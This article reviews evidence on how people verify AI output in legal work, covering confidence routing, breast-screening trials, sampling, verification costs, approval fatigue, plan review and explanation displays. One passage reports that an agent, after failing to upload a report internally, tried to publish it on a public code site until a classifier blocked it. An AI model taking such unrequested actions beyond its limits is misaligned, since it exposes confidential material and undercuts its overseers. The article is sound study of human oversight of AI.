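If a tool could report its confidence accurately, our lawyer would need to check only the holdings with confidence scores below 98.1%.

Chow's rule depends only on the model's confidence. In 2018, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed models that learn to defer, which also take into account how accurate the person is. Developers train such a model on past cases that include both the right answer and the person's decision, so that it learns to hand over the cases where the person is likely to do better. For example, it might keep blurred scans on which it is only 60% accurate if people are 55% accurate, and hand over contract clauses on which it is 90% accurate if the lawyer is 99% accurate.

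Both methods need confidence that tracks accuracy. Suppose 8 of 100 holdings are wrong and the lawyer reads only the 50 on which the tool is least confident. If its confidence is informative, perhaps one wrong holding is left in the unread half. If it is uninformative, about four are left, the same as if she had chosen the 50 at random. A model that learns to defer has the same weakness, because it relies on an estimate of whether it or the lawyer will be right, and that estimate can fail when the type of case changes or a different lawyer takes over. Omissions are especially hard for both methods to catch, since a tool that never found the later ruling may still report high confidence.

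In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) measured how much review this kind of routing saves. He ran four language models on six kinds of financial document work, such as extracting the terms of a fund, and set a limit of 1% for errors left after review. He chose each confidence threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. When the tool stated no confidence, the reviewer had no basis for skipping anything and had to review 100% of its output. When the tool had to cite its sources and state its confidence, the share fell to 49%, and errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 set-ups. Having the tool also check its own work cut the share to 44%, but it roughly doubled the running time, and errors stayed within the limit in 16 of 20 set-ups.

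Halving the review is a substantial saving, but three failures in 20 are too many for a firm that needs the limit to hold. Most of the documents were also synthetic and cleaner than real ones. The task in Ahuja's study that most resembles summarising opinions is summarising real fund filings. On that task the stated confidence was almost worthless, because a right statement received higher confidence than a wrong one only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

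A firm therefore has to test how well a tool's stated confidence matches its accuracy before relying on it. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026), a mathematical study of when to pass items from an AI system to a person, gives the example of a tool that reports 99% confidence that some code is correct. According to the study, measuring the tool's real accuracy at each confidence level generally requires data that people have verified, such as data from a pilot. People also make mistakes when verifying. In Ahuja's study, one answer key was wrong, so two models lost marks for correct answers until he noticed an implausible result.

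Some systems use agreement between several AI agents as a substitute for confidence. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine agents that vote on an answer. In one of its scenarios, each agent is normally wrong 20% of the time, but in one case in ten something misleads them all and each is wrong 90% of the time. Under those assumptions, a unanimous vote is wrong slightly more often (24% of cases) than a five-to-four vote (21%), because a shared mistake is one of the main reasons that all nine agree.

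Where a checker helps most depends on whether it makes the same mistake as the agents. A checker that is wrong only 2% of the time in every case helps most on unanimous votes. If the checker always fails when the agents do, checking unanimous votes makes the results slightly worse, so it should check close votes instead. A lawyer who opens the opinions is more like the first checker, and another language model working from the same faulty search results is more like the second.

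### One reader or two in breast screening

The best test of routing by risk comes from medicine. In European breast screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial used an AI risk score to decide which mammograms needed the second reader. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total.

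AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading. Both methods produced almost the same number of false positives (772 and 765), which are women called back who did not have cancer. Radiologists made 44% fewer readings with AI support (61,248 instead of 109,692).

Those results could not show how many cancers the lighter check had missed. To find out, the researchers followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results in January 2026:

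| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Catch rate (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, as *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* also notes. The true effect could lie between 35% fewer interval cancers and 18% more. But the researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more, so the trial met its main goal. The improvement in the catch rate was statistically significant.

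The trial shows that a programme can remove most second readings without a large increase in missed cancers. It doesn't show that the routing improved detection, because the software also marked suspicious areas on images that scored 8 or more, which may explain the extra cancers found. Readers could also see the risk scores, which the researchers hoped would make them more alert to high-risk images. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial provides no evidence for skipping human review of low-risk cases altogether. The radiologists did not simply follow the software. They were told to call back women in the highest risk group unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they called back only 38.9% of them.

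The results come from one country, one AI product and mostly experienced readers. Other trials changed the work in different ways. In one trial described in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), AI replaced one of the two radiologists and detection did not fall. The review calculates a combined result for three such studies but advises against using it, because the studies were designed to answer different questions.

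A law firm could copy the design by giving every brief one reader and sending the riskiest to a second, but it would struggle to produce the risk score. The MASAI researchers could confirm cancers from tissue samples and find many of the missed ones in a cancer registry, but a law firm has no similar record of which of its briefs left out a controlling case.

### Checking a sample

When there is too much output to check in full and no reliable score, a firm can examine a random sample. Lawyers do this with the files that document-review software rejects and call it an elusion test.

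Suppose they read 300 rejected documents and find no relevant ones. If 1% of all the rejected documents were relevant, the chance of drawing 300 irrelevant ones in a row would be

0.99^300 ≈ 4.9%

They can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. In general, a sample of n items with no errors puts the error rate below about 3/n. This limit depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the size of the collection.

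Even if fewer than 1% of the rejected files are relevant, the software may have missed a lot of them. If it rejected 950,000 files, up to about 9,500 of those could be relevant. If it also found 45,000 relevant files, it may have missed as many as 17% of all the relevant files. An elusion test is therefore of little use until someone compares the possible misses with the number of relevant files found.

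Williams is right that this reasoning cannot show that an individual brief is free of errors, because a brief is a single document rather than a sample from a fixed collection. If one of its 20 citations is invented and the lawyer checks five at random, she has a 75% chance of missing it. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (Gogovi, 2026) teaches students to verify every reference from a general chatbot, but says that checking this same share, 25%, is enough for most research when the tool extracts information directly from papers. The paper reports no test of that figure. A 25% sample may be reasonable for notes towards a literature review, where one wrong detail does limited harm, but one invented case in a brief can be enough for a sanction.

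Sampling is still a good way to estimate p for the cost test. A firm that has a tool summarise 5,000 similar leases can check 300 at random and decide whether the rest need individual review. For a brief, looking up citations is worth the cost unless fewer than 0.2% are invented, so a firm would need about 1,400 correct citations in a row to justify skipping the lookup on cost grounds. For holdings, the threshold is 1.9%, so about 155 correct holdings in a row would be enough. A sample supports these decisions only if it comes from the same tool doing the same kind of work.

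### Whether checking cancels the time saved

Even if each check is worth doing on its own, the checks together may take up all the time that the AI saved. In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) argues that this will often happen in legal practice, because language models can't determine whether a statement is true, users can't see how the models reached an answer, and lawyers must stand behind everything they file. He concludes that any gain in efficiency is matched by a greater need to verify by hand, so the net value is often negligible. In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), he calls this a hypothesis and applies it to research, drafting and document review.

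Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique from a practitioner's point of view, objects that Yuvaraj has no data on how long lawyers take. It adds that lawyers already verify everything, including memos from juniors, and that editing a decent draft is faster than starting from scratch. A lawyer replying in the comments pointed out that a real case is quick to confirm, but an invented one can take a long time to rule out because there is nothing to find. The lawyer also argued that the burden of checking includes looking for what the AI left out.

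Which side is right depends on how long checking takes compared with doing the work by hand. Suppose our lawyer would need ten hours to research and write a brief that cites 20 cases. With the tool, she spends half an hour writing instructions and waiting. Looking up the citations takes another half hour, reading the opinions takes three hours and 20 minutes, and the separate search takes an hour. The total is five hours and 20 minutes, plus the time to fix any errors. Even if the tool never made a mistake, she would work less than twice as fast. If she didn't trust a one-hour search and spent six hours repeating the research, the total would be ten hours and 20 minutes, which is longer than doing the work by hand.

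In this example, she would have spent much of the checking time reading the opinions anyway. The tool saves her time on searching and drafting but almost none on reading. Slaw is therefore right that verification is an ordinary part of the job, but this also limits how much time AI can save.

Lijo uses published figures to show how much review can reduce the speedup from AI. When OpenAI announced GDPval, a set of tasks from many professions, it said that leading models could do them about 100 times faster than experts. In the GDPval paper, GPT-5 made the work only 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast when an expert reviewed the output and redid whatever failed. Even if every output had been perfect, review time would have limited the speedup to 3.6 times. Newer models fail less often than GPT-5, which dates from August 2025, but only faster review would raise that limit.

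*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) timed each part of the work on six damage reports for medical devices, three written with an AI tool and three without. The tool halved the writing time and cut document research time by a third. The final review took twice as long, but total time still fell by 30%. Six reports are too few for a reliable estimate.

Legal evidence is also mixed. The law students who reviewed default judgments with an AI assistant spent about a quarter less time on each requirement, because confirming a quoted passage was faster than finding it. But some of the lawyers whom Han and colleagues interviewed said that tracing every AI citation took longer than doing the verification themselves. Ahuja makes a similar distinction: a tool is worth using even if a person reviews everything when checking takes much less work than producing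 the output, as in extracting fields from a form, but not when checking takes nearly as much work as making the decision.

Yuvaraj's hypothesis is therefore most plausible for open-ended research in a high-stakes case, where the main danger is an omission and finding it means repeating the search. It is least plausible for work whose answer a person can confirm at a glance.

The effect of better tools is less clear. Yuvaraj expects more trust in AI to make mistakes more harmful and verification more important. In Lijo's model, a sensible worker spends less time checking as the tool improves, but the time falls slowly. In his example, each tenfold drop in the error rate removes about 11.5 minutes of checking per task. The finished work becomes no more accurate at first, because the worker checks less. Accuracy improves only when the tool is so reliable that checking is no longer worthwhile,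 at an error rate of about 0.85%. Lawyers must check the citations in court filings however good the tool is, so in litigation better tools may save less time than the model predicts and produce briefs with fewer errors.

Reported savings may also come from people who skip the check. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that compared nine figures in each brief with company filings. When he gave it an error rate one-tenth of the drafting tool's true rate, it checked seven fewer figures per brief. The reviewer finished faster but let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when he gave it the true rate. The experiment involved no people, so it only illustrates how such a saving can arise.

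To judge a claim about saved time, a firm therefore needs to count the errors in the finished work as well as the hours. Lijo suggests dividing the minutes saved per task by the extra errors per task. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and leaves three more errors in every 100 finished tasks, it saves 600 minutes for each extra error. The tool is worth using only if such an error takes less than ten hours to fix.

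## Checking before, during or after the AI's work

A firm that has decided to add a check must also decide when to do it. Suppose our lawyer hands an agent the whole research task, from framing the question to drafting the argument. If the agent picks the wrong state's law and she notices only when she reads the draft, she has to start again.

An early check can therefore pay even if it catches nothing that a later check would have missed. Suppose there is a 3% chance that the agent misframes the question, that reading its plan takes five minutes and reveals the mistake 80% of the time, and that finding the mistake later would waste five hours. Reading the plan then saves an average of

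0.03 × 0.80 × 300 minutes = 7.2 minutes

These figures are invented, but the result holds whenever late corrections are expensive and the early look is quick.

### Five moments to step in

| Moment | Errors it can catch | Errors it cannot catch | Cost in attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits set in advance | Kinds of action that someone foresaw, such as emailing a client's file | Bad work within the limits, such as a misread opinion | Low: mostly once, when someone writes the limits |
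| Agreement on a plan | The wrong question, state or dates, or a court missing from the search | Mistakes in carrying out the plan, and unannounced departures from it | Low: a few minutes per task |
| Approval of single actions | A harmful action, before it happens | A search the agent never proposes, or an error spread over many harmless steps | High: an interruption for every action |
| Monitoring during the run | An agent that is going in circles or drifting off the task | Fast actions, and errors that look like normal work | Very high: constant attention |
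| Review of the finished product | Invented cases, altered quotations, misstated holdings | Most omissions, and harm already done | High, but the reviewer can choose when to do it |

Limits are a check only in a loose sense, because nobody examines a particular output. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes writing a specification of what an application may do and where it must pause for a person. Separate software then enforces the specification, so the limits don't depend on the agent following them. Our lawyer's firm could let an agent read case-law databases but give it no access to email or the court's filing system, and these limits would work equally well at any hour.

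Monitoring an agent while it runs seems the most thorough option, but it is hard to do well. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its output alone, so they also need to supervise it as it works. However, they explain that agents produce reasoning, plans and tool calls faster than anyone can read them, and that people who only watch gradually lose their understanding of the situation. In 1983, Bainbridge described a version of this problem as an irony of automation, because the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

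Mitchell and colleagues want designers to support overseers better, for example with pauses at strategic points and staff rotation. Their position paper draws on other people's research. Its argument against relying on final review is stronger for omissions than for citations, because a lawyer can still look up citations at the end.

### AI early and AI late in the Minnesota trial

Four law professors at the University of Minnesota, Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz, tested whether using AI early in a project harms a person's later work without it. Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (2026), describes a randomised trial with about 100 second- and third-year law students. Each student played an associate whose partner had sent five sources on an unfamiliar subject, restrictions that bind the later owners of personal property. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI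 Erode Legal Reasoning?* sets out the four tasks:

| Task | Time limit | Early-AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine the sources into a memo on the rule | 75 minutes | AI | No AI |
| Answer six multiple-choice questions without notes | 10 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Apply the rule to a client's facts, with the first memo at hand | 60 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Revise the second memo | 20 minutes | AI | AI |

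The AI was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the American Arbitration Association interview *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz explains that the researchers told the early-AI group to upload the sources and ask for a synthesis. The students then had to read the sources themselves, check the output against them and ask follow-up questions. The trial therefore tested AI combined with a human check.

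According to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, the AI improved these students' first memo by 50% to 70%, and they also did better when they then applied the rule without it. The researchers had expected them to struggle without the AI because they would have engaged less with the sources.

Schwarcz thinks the AI helped students understand the law, because their later advantage disappears once the researchers account for the quality of the first memo. But students could consult that memo while writing the second, so better notes could explain the advantage even if they understood the law no better. The multiple-choice questions are better evidence of understanding because students answered them without notes. Early AI use did not reduce comprehension on those questions, which is reassuring but doesn't show that it improved comprehension.

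A reader of *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026), on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, objected that the control group had too little time to absorb the sources. Schwarcz replied that the packet was only 12 pages and that the researchers had tested the time limit beforehand. The control group used 69 of the 75 minutes on average, which he takes as a sign that the limit was long enough. An average that close to the limit could also mean that many students ran out of time. Schwarcz agrees that some would have done better with more time, but points out that lawyers also work to deadlines.

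In the last task, when everyone used AI to revise, weaker memos tended to improve but some of the stronger ones got worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students with 20 minutes left accepted edits that blurred their precise wording, though he calls this speculation. Chance may also explain some of the pattern, because luck plays some part in any grade and memos with unusually high or low scores tend to score closer to the average the next time. No group revised without AI, so the trial can't show how much of the pattern the AI caused.

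The trial varied when students had AI, not when a person checked its work, so it doesn't show that checking a plan works better than checking a draft. The published accounts also don't give the number of AI errors the students caught. The students received all the sources they needed, so the AI couldn't miss a controlling case in a search. The result does count against one objection to early AI use, that a lawyer who starts from an AI synthesis won't know the law well enough to review the later work. That need not be true of lawyers who also read the sources, at least over a single afternoon. Nobody has shown whether the result holds after years of working this way.

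In Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, Schwarcz advises lawyers to use AI for narrow, well-defined parts of a project and to limit its use when they are tired or close to a deadline. The advice is sensible, but the trial didn't test it directly, because no group used AI for the whole project at once or revised when fresh.

### Whose answer comes first

A reviewer can form her own view before seeing the AI's answer, or she can start by examining the AI's answer. Mitchell and colleagues point to anchoring bias, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, which makes people more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before making their own. A reviewer who has already committed to an answer will also notice when the AI disagrees with her, so she knows where to look. But forming a view takes time, and a lawyer who researches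 the whole question first has little left to delegate to the AI.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested cognitive forcing functions, which are interface features that make people think before they accept an AI's advice. One design made people decide before they saw the AI's recommendation and then let them change their answer. Another made them wait for the recommendation, and a third showed it only if they asked. These designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with interfaces that simply displayed a recommendation and an explanation.

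The better people performed with a system, the less they tended to like and trust it. People who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more from the forcing functions than others did, so a firm can't expect the same gain from every reviewer. The main finding concerns the forcing functions as a group, so it doesn't show that answering first is better than having to wait.

Studies of language models give less support for answering first. In the study of false reliance, physicians answered every question on their own before seeing the AI's advice, yet they resisted only about a third of the wrong advice that seemed to have a supporting source. Answering first may still have helped a little, since the study had no group that saw the advice first for comparison. The 2026 diagnosis trial varied the order, and AI helped either way.

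*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) applies the idea to writing with AI, where the user reviews the system's plan. According to its review of earlier work, too much friction can increase mental load and reduce performance or trust. If a firm makes its lawyers justify every AI output they accept, they may type the same sentence each time.

For our lawyer, briefly answering the question first is probably worth the effort. Before the agent starts, she can spend five minutes writing down the answer she expects and the cases that any competent search should find. If one of those cases is missing from the agent's results, she has reason to doubt the search. Researching the whole question first makes sense only for an issue that could decide the case.

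### Why frequent approval requests lose their value

The best evidence on approving individual actions comes from programming. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Until recently, it asked the user by default to approve each action. Repeated requests can lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

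*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are safe. To find out what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. Partway through each session, it replaced the routine command shown in one prompt with a clearly dangerous one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

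Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. Anthropic also ran the same commands past an automated classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and risky. The company's totals imply the following overlap:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

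The classifier's catch rate was 89%. Adding the testers as a second check would have raised it to only 89.6%, because they caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. That is about 5%, well below their overall rate of 13.6%, so the commands that the classifier missed were also harder for people to spot.

The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, although testers who got through that many prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, since even fresh testers approved about five dangerous commands in six. Some may not have understood the command, and others may not have cared what happened in a test environment that held none of their own work. Sending fewer requests would reduce fatigue but wouldn't help someone who can't recognise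 the danger.

Anthropic sells the product and published the study to support replacing manual approval with the classifier. The comparison doesn't include false alarm rates for the testers or the classifier, so we can't tell how much harmless work each would have stopped. The company also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged. It found serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users had chosen between manual approval and the classifier themselves, and an AI model graded the harm, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

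Anthropic reports that 62% of users had already, at some point, switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. The company's new default sends each action to the classifier and goes back to asking the user after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

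A legal research agent that required approval for every step would have the same problem. If it took 300 steps and our lawyer spent ten seconds on each, she would spend 50 minutes approving them. Almost all of the steps would be running a search or opening an opinion, which are harmless. She also couldn't discover a missing search this way, because she would see only the searches the agent proposed.

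### Plans get more scrutiny than single steps

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to approve a single action. Users review one plan rather than dozens of requests, and the plan describes the whole task in terms they understand, so they can compare it with what they wanted even if they can't judge a particular command.

The difference shows that people engage with plans, but it doesn't measure how often they catch errors. Someone may reject a plan because it contains an error, because they prefer another approach or because they have changed their mind. Anthropic doesn't say how many rejected plans were wrong, or how many bad plans people approved.

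An agent may depart from even a good plan. If a database is unavailable, for example, it may switch to a weaker one and carry on. Yet Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for the agent's later behaviour. Approving a plan is therefore much more useful if the software pauses when the agent departs from it. In Luo and Leon-Garcia's design, the run can stop at set points to get a person's permission or clarification.

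A plan that says "research the limitation period and draft the argument" gives our lawyer nothing to check. A useful plan lists the state, courts, date range and databases, and describes how the agent will look for later decisions that narrow the rule. She should also be able to edit the plan, for example to add a missing court, because she would have little chance of noticing that omission in the finished brief.

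### From approving to interrupting

People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Blockchain News gives figures from a report that Anthropic published in February 2026, before it changed the default:

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent acts without asking | About 20% | Over 40%, by 750 sessions |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | About 5% | About 9% |

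Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users interrupt the agent more during complex tasks. They seem to have moved from approving each action to letting the agent run and stepping in when something looks wrong. This could be a better use of their attention, since they choose when to intervene instead of answering every request.

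The figures don't show that it is safer. A user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing, but one who has turned off approval requests has to interrupt it, so some of the increase in interruptions may only reflect the change of setting. People who disliked the agent's work probably also gave up long before their 750th session. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a reprint of Anthropic's report, includes the company's caution that some users may be adjusting the product to their preferences as they get to know it. None of these figures measures how many errors users caught or let pass.

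Interrupting also depends on seeing the problem in time. A programmer may recognise a failing test at a glance, but our lawyer would see a list of plausible case names scrolling past, and the one that mattered might be missing.

### Actions that nobody can undo

Only a check beforehand can prevent harm from an irreversible action. If the agent writes a poor paragraph, the lawyer can easily delete it the next morning. But if it sends the client's confidential memo to the other side, a review the next morning will find the error too late to prevent any of the harm.

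Whether an action can be undone depends on the setting as much as on the action. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, describe a range of authority people can give an agent, from making recommendations, through taking reversible actions with approval, to changing things directly. They also note that a short software request may affect a live bank or hospital, while an elaborate virtual world can run in a resettable simulator. In legal work, even a search may permanently disclose a client's secret if someone types it into an outside service.

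Anthropic describes one such case from its own offices, in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt and prompted the user for a decision. Someone who had approved the original plan would have had no reason to expect the agent to try publishing the report.

In May 2026, an international meeting on AI safety in Singapore produced a consensus report with ten principles for managing agents. Because nobody can approve every action during a long agent run, the principle on human oversight calls for human decisions at defined points, matched to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. An organisation can combine approval before an action, monitoring during the run, review of actions in batches, and oversight with the help of other AI systems.

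The report cites a framework from Singapore's government that names four triggers for human approval:

- high-stakes decisions
- irreversible actions
- unusual behaviour by the agent
- limits that the user has set

The principle also allows graduated autonomy, which means asking for fewer approvals once an agent has been shown to be reliable. A long record of approvals is poor evidence of reliability when users approve nearly everything. A firm needs to know how often the agent was right, for example from tests with seeded errors, where known mistakes are placed in the material to see whether reviewers find them.

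The principle also doesn't solve the problem Anthropic's testers had, because asking a person before a dangerous action helps only if the person recognises the danger. Asking about fewer actions should help a little. If two of an agent's 300 actions are dangerous and it asks about all of them, one request in 150 deserves a refusal. If it asks only about ten unusual or irreversible actions, including those two, one in five does. But since even fresh testers missed most dangerous commands, a firm should block whatever it never needs the agent to do, and keep approvals for actions that are sometimes right.

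### Checks in time when an agent does the research

If an agent researches and drafts our lawyer's brief, the checks could happen at these points. The times for the last two checks come from the earlier example of a brief with 20 cases, and the others are rough guesses.

| When | What the lawyer or firm does | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Before any run | The firm gives the agent read-only access to approved databases and no access to email or court filing | Once |
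| Before this run | The lawyer writes down the answer she expects and the cases she already knows | 5 minutes |
| Before this run | She reads and edits the plan: question, state, courts, dates, databases | 10 minutes |
| During the run | She approves nothing unless the agent departs from the plan or wants to send something outside the firm | Rare |
| After the search, before drafting | She compares the cases with her list, looks them up in a citator and does her own separate search | 1 hour |
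| After the last edit | She looks up every citation and reads the opinions against the locked text | 3 hours 50 minutes |
| At the end | She signs and files the brief herself | A few minutes |

This adds about 15 minutes to the checks she would do anyway. Skipping approval of individual searches saves her more time than that, and those approvals would have caught almost nothing.

A fully automatic run would skip the stop between searching and drafting. That stop gives her a chance to find the ruling that narrowed her rule before the agent drafts, so that the agent can build the argument around it. If she finds the ruling afterwards, the argument may be beyond repair, and she would then have to discard a polished draft with the deadline closer. She might also be tempted to decide that the ruling doesn't matter.

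She can't move the last reading earlier, even though she will have seen some of the opinions during the search, because late edits can add new errors, as they did in *Del Biaggio*. The Minnesota result is another reason to be careful with late changes. If she wants the agent to polish the prose, it should do so before she locks the text, while she still has time to compare the versions and restore any sentence that became less precise.

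## Giving reviewers what they need to find errors

Our lawyer has 20 citations to check in the final reading. The information on the screen beside each one affects how fast she works and which errors she notices. A display helps if it makes checking a claim easier than redoing the work behind it. If it only makes the claim more convincing, she will accept more of the tool's output, including more of its errors.

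### When an explanation helps

In most experiments, explanations did not help people tell good AI advice from bad, although designers expected them to, and in some they increased overreliance. To account for these results, Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. They think it matters much less whether the explanation faithfully describes how the AI reached that answer.

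The main example is a maze. If an AI system's only output is that a route to the exit exists, a person has to trust it or solve the maze herself. If the system also draws the route, she can check whether the line crosses a wall. By contrast, a system might label a film review as positive and highlight the words that most influenced the label. Those words may all be cheerful even though the review ends in disappointment, so she still has to read the whole review.

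Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people with AI outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the results were known.

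On this argument, even a poor tool can be useful. Suppose a tool is right only 10% of the time, but a person can see at once when it is. She accepts those answers and does the rest herself, with 80% accuracy. Her overall accuracy is then

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%

Some displays let reviewers confirm that something exists but not that it doesn't. A drawn route that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no exit. An opinion open at the right page can confirm that a court accepted our lawyer's argument, but it can't show that no later court narrowed the rule.

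Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested a similar argument in five studies with 731 people (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2022). They treat overreliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. Participants chose a maze's true exit from four options, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw its route.

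Showing the route made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest ones, which took the most effort to solve unaided. When the researchers wrote the route out as "left, up, right" instead of drawing it, people overrelied about as much as with no explanation. When they coloured the route blue after it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw that version. Paying 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze also reduced overreliance, which is some evidence that people check more carefully when more is at stake.

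Every wrong answer in these studies came with a route that visibly crossed a wall, but a language model can explain a wrong legal answer without making any visible mistake. The studies therefore show that people will use an explanation that makes errors easy to spot, but they don't show that ordinary written explanations do this.

### Written explanations and quoted passages

A language model's explanation comes from the same kind of system that may have made the error. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarizes experiments from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. The 2025 paper also found that contradictions within an explanation can act as a warning, though this helps only when the model contradicts itself.

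Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared an AI explanation with two other kinds of supporting information. They asked 162 members of the public to judge AI-generated answers to questions about three conservation news articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong because the researchers had told the model to make up plausible false ones. One group could consult the full article, another saw three passages that a keyword search had matched to the answer, and a third saw the AI explanation.

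| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Catch rate | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |
| False alarm rate | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |

The last two rows follow from the published averages if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, and the three groups were about equally confident. But the people with explanations caught far fewer errors. The overall score doesn't show this because they also accepted nearly every right answer. Per 100 answers, people with the explanation saved roughly 34 minutes compared with those who had the full article, but missed about ten more errors.

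The test put explanations at a disadvantage. The researchers instructed the model to justify every answer, right or wrong, although its output sometimes included objections to the wrong ones. They also told participants that a different AI would check each answer and report whether it was correct. The result is therefore a strong warning about one-sided justifications that look like independent checks. An explanation that gives the arguments for and against an answer might work better.

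Quoted passages can leave out an exception that appears two pages later, because the search looks for text resembling the claim. People with passages rejected more right answers, perhaps because the passages lacked something they needed to confirm them. For answers that summarised or combined several facts, people with the full article were more accurate than those with explanations. They were also more accurate than those with passages, but that difference could be due to chance. Our lawyer may be able to check a date or a quotation against a passage, but she needs the full opinion to check a statement of the rule.

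### Highlighting in the original document

Highlighting lets readers see a passage in its original context. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, tested highlighting in early 2022 with 206 students from nine American law schools. Each student read three complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, and answered questions about the facts and legal claims in them. The researchers randomly gave students no AI help, a one-sentence AI summary of each complaint, AI highlighting, or both. The model that wrote the summaries also produced the highlighting, which was darker on the words that had most influenced the summary.

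Students without AI took 1,338 seconds on average, and those with highlighting alone took 941, or 30% less. Accuracy was between 85% and 88% in all four groups. Highlighting had no measurable effect on how students rated the strength of a case, how much they wrote or whether they read to the end. Summaries alone changed neither speed nor quality. Students with both highlighting and summaries were faster than those with neither, but slower than those with highlighting alone.

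The researchers don't know why highlighting worked, but their evidence tends to rule out the obvious reason, that it marked the answers. The result doesn't contradict the several failures of highlighting that Fok and Weld list, because those experiments asked people to judge an AI's recommendation, while Nielsen's students were answering questions about a document.

The experiment provides little evidence about finding AI errors because it used only complaints whose summaries two attorneys had both rated ready to publish. Of the 100 complaints in the pool, 58 met that standard. Two of the four researchers work at Thomson Reuters, which supplied the tool, but a university paid for the study and the contract guaranteed academic freedom.

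Nielsen and colleagues also describe a 2021 study in which two attorneys reviewed the summaries. With the same influence-based highlighting, they took 83 seconds per complaint instead of 148. Highlighting words that appeared in both the summary and the complaint saved no time. The attorneys also trusted the summaries more with the influence-based highlighting, but the study didn't measure quality closely enough to show whether that trust was justified.

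### Links to sources

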